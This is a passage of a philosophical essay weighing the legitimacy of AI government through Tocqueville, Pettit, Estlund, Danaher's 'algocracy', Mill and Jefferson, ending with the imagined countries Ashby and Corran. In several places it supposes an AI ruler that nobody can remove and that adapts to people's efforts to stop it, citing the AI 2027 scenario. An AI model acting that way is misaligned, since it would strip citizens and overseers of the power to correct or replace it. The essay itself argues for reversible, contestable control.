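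Alexis de Tocqueville described a similar danger in *Democracy in America* in 1840. He imagined a power "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild" that would provide for people's needs and manage their affairs. Unlike a parent, who prepares children for adulthood, this power would try to keep people in permanent childhood. It would cover society with small, complicated rules, somewhat like the rules the invented benefits office ended up with.

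Tocqueville thought people might elect such a government and console themselves with having chosen their own guardians. He considered this far better than being governed by a ruler who answered to nobody. But he doubted it would last, because people who never managed anything themselves would gradually lose the ability to choose good leaders.

Tocqueville was inclined to think freedom mattered more in small things than in great ones, because people meet small restrictions every day and slowly get used to giving way. If he was right, routine decisions may not be the safest ones to automate, though governments usually treat them that way. But someone whose passport is renewed by a machine has lost no freedom she had when a clerk did it. It would be more serious if AI took over work that citizens do together, such as serving on juries or running schools and towns. Tocqueville's remedies were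 voluntary associations, independent courts, a free press and local bodies made up of private citizens. A country could keep all of these alongside an AI administration, so his objection applies most strongly to a society that leaves its citizens nothing to run.

### Kindness and knowledge do not give a right to rule

The philosopher Philip Pettit's objection would apply even if people under AI rule remained energetic and public-spirited. He defines freedom as *non-domination*, which means that a person is free to choose only if nobody has the power to interfere with her choice at will, whether or not anyone wants to. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree by this definition, because he depends on the master staying kind.

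Arneson discusses the example of a troll under a bridge who could stop anyone from crossing. The troll is firmly disposed never to do so, and everyone knows this. By Pettit's definition, the troll still dominates the people who cross. An AI government that nobody could remove would dominate its citizens in the same way, however well it treated them. Pettit thinks citizens can avoid domination by the state if they share control over it and can contest what it does.

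Arneson finds this too strict. Pettit also says that free people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference, and the people on the bridge could do that with the troll. Arneson adds that a powerful but harmless state might be the only thing that can stop private citizens from bullying one another. If so, he thinks people should accept the state's power over them as the lesser evil. An AI system might, for example, protect a tenant from her landlord or a claimant from a spiteful official. *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy*, a later chapter by Danaher, similarly argues that algorithmic government can both free people and enslave them. But these arguments do not show that the protection has to be irrevocable. The tenant would be safer if she and her fellow citizens could replace the system.

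A machine might not count as a master. Arneson points out that Niko Kolodny, who defends democracy as part of social equality, requires only that citizens have equal influence over political decisions. If a random process that nobody controlled settled every question, all citizens would have equal influence, namely none, and nobody would be anyone's superior. An AI system that no human controlled might seem to meet this condition, but unlike a random process, it would pursue goals and could adjust to people's efforts to stop it, which makes it more like a master than a lottery. In practice, the people who trained, owned and repaired it would also have some power.

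David Estlund accepts that some people know more about politics than others, but calls it a fallacy to infer that the expert should be the boss. As Danaher explains, Estlund thinks a government may use force against people only if it can justify its procedures with reasons they can understand and could not reasonably reject. People might reasonably reject rule by the wise because they suspect the supposedly wise of hidden biases.

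They would have similar grounds for suspicion of an AI ruler. Tests can show that a model knows tax law, but not that it gives the right weight to the interests of landlords and tenants. Even Arneson, who is open to giving competent people more power, says nobody knows how to design a neutral test of moral competence in politics. He also agrees that expertise alone gives nobody a right to rule. Experts might write better laws and still leave society worse off, for instance because people would lose the encouragement that voting gives them to cooperate for the common good. He and Estlund disagree only if an AI government would have better results overall. Arneson would then accept it, but Estlund would still need a justification that the people under it could not reasonably reject.

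### The threat of algocracy

Danaher developed Estlund's concern into an argument about algorithms, which he calls the threat of algocracy. It has two premises and a conclusion.

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithmic systems limits people's ability to do either.
3. Reliance on these systems therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

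The first premise requires people to understand more than a system's general purpose. If software picks out likely tax evaders, Danaher thinks taxpayers must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, though they need not follow every calculation. He illustrates the second premise with Amazon warehouses where software assigns each item to wherever there is space. Workers know the purpose of the arrangement but cannot find items without the software. Danaher thinks governments could build something similar on a much larger scale, beginning with systems that people can easily follow.

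The second premise is not true at every stage. In the invented benefits office, it became true only after the move to sign-off.

Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both procedures and results, so better results can compensate for some loss of participation and understanding. An algorithm might catch tax evaders whom overworked inspectors would miss, or treat minorities more fairly than biased officials do. He therefore does not recommend simply dismantling such systems.

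### Would explainable systems or human enhancement help?

Danaher sees three obstacles to replacing opaque systems with ones people can understand. Companies and governments keep many systems secret, a system that is easier to interpret may be less useful, and results often come from many programs interacting. Legislatures could remove much of the first obstacle by refusing to buy secret systems. The other two are harder to remove, and an explanation that only specialists could follow would leave everyone else dependent on them.

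Even a perfect explanation would meet only half of the first premise. Suppose an AI system cuts a family's housing allowance and clearly explains why. The family may see that the rule is unfair to large households, but the explanation gives them no way to change it. Explainable systems would therefore help people contest decisions but could not replace elections, appeals or public consultation.

Danaher also considers drugs or implants that would improve people's ability to acquire knowledge, an idea he defended in 2013. Modest enhancement would raise more people to about the level of the ablest humans today. This would reduce the advantage of experts, but even then nobody could follow a system that depends on billions of pieces of data. Radical enhancement might merge people with the machines. This is highly speculative, and Danaher doubts that individuals would remain distinct enough for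 political participation to mean what it means now.

He thinks the most promising answer may be to combine two of these remedies. The law would restrict governments to systems that the ablest humans could understand, and enhancement would enable everyone else to understand them too. He doubts that the enhancement technology would arrive in time. However, the legal limit would provide most of the benefit, and a government could adopt it without waiting for implants. Education and independent experts could help citizens judge the systems, although this would not bring everyone up to the experts' level.

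Personal AI assistants are a more practical possibility. In 2016 Danaher objected that most people could not build their own, but this matters less now that anyone can use a chatbot. His other objection still matters, because an assistant might win a claimant's appeal without her understanding the decision or the argument against it. Her challenge would be effective, but she would have to trust two AI systems instead of one.

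### What would count as consent?

A defender of AI rule could answer that people may choose to live under a government they do not understand, just as a patient may consent to an operation without understanding its details. But the patient knows what the operation is for, could have refused it, and can refuse further treatment afterwards.

Voters would need to know what they were agreeing to. In Wuttke and colleagues' experiment, people who read about the benefits of AI trusted government more, but a warning about dependency reversed the effect. A vote held after a campaign that mentioned only the benefits would therefore be poor evidence of consent. Even after an honest campaign, voters could not know how an AI government would behave in fifty years. People often vote without knowing the consequences, which is reasonable when they can vote again.

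Consent also requires a real chance to refuse. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, distinguish consent from compliance. In their example, companies follow European rules because breaking them would be expensive, which does not show that the companies approve of the rules. They also argue that American agencies often introduce algorithmic systems without a legislative vote, and that the people affected cannot refuse them and get legal protection only after the harm. Someone who applies to an automated benefits office because there is no other has likewise complied without consenting. David Hume made a similar point in 1748 about a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep. The man does not consent to the captain's authority by staying on board, since his only alternative is to jump into the sea.

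Individuals cannot each have a veto, because tax evaders would then refuse audits. Mei and Broyde would require authorisation by representative institutions, and would let bodies such as tenant councils and tribal governments reject systems within their own areas. This is more realistic than asking each person to consent to each system, but it leaves a minority living under systems it voted against, so individuals would also need a right of appeal.

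Even willing acceptance may be suspect if people have adjusted their wishes to what they can get. Philosophers call such wishes *adaptive preferences*. In a 1983 book, Jon Elster illustrated them with the fable of the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Mill saw that a good despotism could form the minds of a whole people, who would then consent to it. If 90 per cent of people who had grown up under AI rule approved of it, their approval would be weak evidence that it was good for them.

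A fairer test would restore people's choice of government. Some districts could be given an elected council with real power, so that people there could compare it with their old government. If approval of AI rule stayed near 90 per cent, it would deserve respect. If it fell to 50 per cent, much of the earlier approval probably came from having no alternative.

But adaptation alone does not prove that people are mistaken. An injured athlete who comes to love coaching has adapted sensibly, and people in democracies may value voting partly because they grew up with it. It matters more whether people formed their preferences with good information and other options available. Approval would mean more in a country with a free press and some towns still under human government than under Tegmark's benevolent dictator, whom nobody can safely oppose.

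### Consent that nobody can withdraw

Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. The usual reason for letting people make their own choices is respect for their freedom, and that reason does not apply to a choice that would end the person's freedom for good. Similarly, a country might respect a vote to hand government to AI because it believes people should govern themselves, but that belief would give it no reason to do so if the vote ended self-government permanently.

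Mill accepted that ordinary life requires commitments that limit people's freedom, and in *Considerations on Representative Government* he even allowed a temporary dictatorship in an extreme emergency. He required that it be strictly limited in time and that the dictator use the power to remove whatever prevented the nation from being free. By this standard, a country could let AI run its hospitals during an epidemic, provided control returned to people on a fixed date.

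The comparison with slavery is imperfect because a master can decide where a slave lives and whom he marries, whereas people under AI rule might keep all their private freedoms and lose only their political ones. Some people might reasonably consider that a small loss in return for peace and prosperity. There could also be good reasons to make an agreement irrevocable. In *AI 2027*, the two governments fear war with each other, so they install an AI they can't dismiss, and a devastating war would destroy more freedom than the treaty does. This is a serious argument for permanently banning certain weapons, but a much weaker one for putting every law permanently beyond human control.

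An irrevocable vote would also bind people who never took part in it. Suppose the electorate contains equal numbers of people of every age from 18 to 80, everyone dies at 80, and 70 per cent vote for permanent AI rule. After 31 years, half of all adults will have reached adulthood since the vote. Those who voted yes will make up only 35 per cent of adults, and after 62 years they will all be dead.

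Thomas Jefferson did a similar calculation in a 1789 letter to James Madison. He thought the earth belonged to the living, and he used the death rates of his time to conclude that every law should expire after 19 years. Madison replied that earlier generations also leave benefits, which later ones may fairly have to pay for. Madison was right that a country cannot start afresh every two decades, and many constitutions bind later generations. Germany's forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy. But that ban protects future citizens' power to choose their governments, whereas permanent AI rule would take it away.

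### Two societies that live equally well

In two imaginary countries, Ashby and Corran, AI systems write and apply all the laws. People in both have the same incomes, health and safety, and are equally satisfied with their lives. A majority in Ashby can vote to end the arrangement and have trained human officials take over within a year, but nobody in Corran can end it.

If the two countries were certain to always be equally well off, and nothing else about them mattered, an instrumentalist such as Arneson would see no reason to prefer either. If Ashby's voters were likely to dismiss a good system in a panic, he might even prefer Corran. But no system is certain to keep working well, and keeping trained officials would cost something.

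Suppose a good year is worth 100 points of well-being, and the officials reduce this to 98 in Ashby. Over a century without trouble, Ashby loses 200 points. Now suppose both AI systems fail after 50 years. Corran's people live at 40 points a year for the rest of the century and lose 3,000 points. Ashby has one year at 40 and then 49 years of human government at 80, so it loses 1,140 points, including the reduction due to the officials. On these invented figures, the officials are worth having if the chance of such a failure is more than about 10 per cent. An instrumentalist's choice between the countries would therefore depend heavily on a risk that nobody knows how to estimate.

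Pettit would judge Corran most harshly, because its people have a master even if it never mistreats them. Ashby's people might not have a master, but Pettit would require more than a majority's power to end the arrangement. If 80 per cent of the population liked the system but it was unfair to the other 20 per cent, the minority would also need courts or other ways to contest the system's decisions. Estlund could not accept Corran just because its AI knows best. He might accept Ashby if its people had authorised the system through a fair democratic procedure and could keep reviewing it.

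Mill and Tocqueville would prefer Ashby too, but it might not satisfy them. People who voted once a decade to keep the AI, and otherwise left everything to it, could become as passive as people in Corran. They might eventually be unable to judge whether it was working. Danaher would have a similar concern if Ashby's laws were too complex to understand, since its citizens would have little idea what they were voting on.

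Most of these philosophers would prefer Ashby, for different reasons, so a government can have good grounds to keep AI rule reversible without first deciding which theory is correct. But Ashby's advantage depends on more than its constitution. If Ashby stopped training officials to save money, its people would keep formal control but lose effective control, which would put them much closer to Corran's position.

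### Do people already live this way?

Defenders of AI rule can reply that people already obey laws and rely on experts they barely influence. One voter among ten million has almost no chance of deciding an election, and few people could check the work of a medicines regulator. Arneson says he does not feel bullied by legislators who pass laws he dislikes. He attributes this mainly to having no personal contact with them, rather than to having had a vote. Danaher accepts that people normally defer to experts, but calls this a compromise that they should probably overcome if they could. He also worries that data-mining systems may widen the gap between experts and everyone else.

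This reply does show that a government can be legitimate without giving each citizen a noticeable influence over its decisions or a full understanding of them. No large state has ever met that standard, so critics who apply it to AI would also have to reject every existing democracy. Many people would also notice little difference in their own lives if they lost the vote.

But people could still lose a lot by losing their collective influence, because ten million voters can together remove a government even though each of them has very little power. A government can also replace its experts, including central bankers. Some people deal with the state more directly than Arneson deals with legislators. Someone whose benefit payments stop by mistake, for example, needs a person who can correct it. If people already have too little influence over their governments, that is a reason to give them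 more rather than less.
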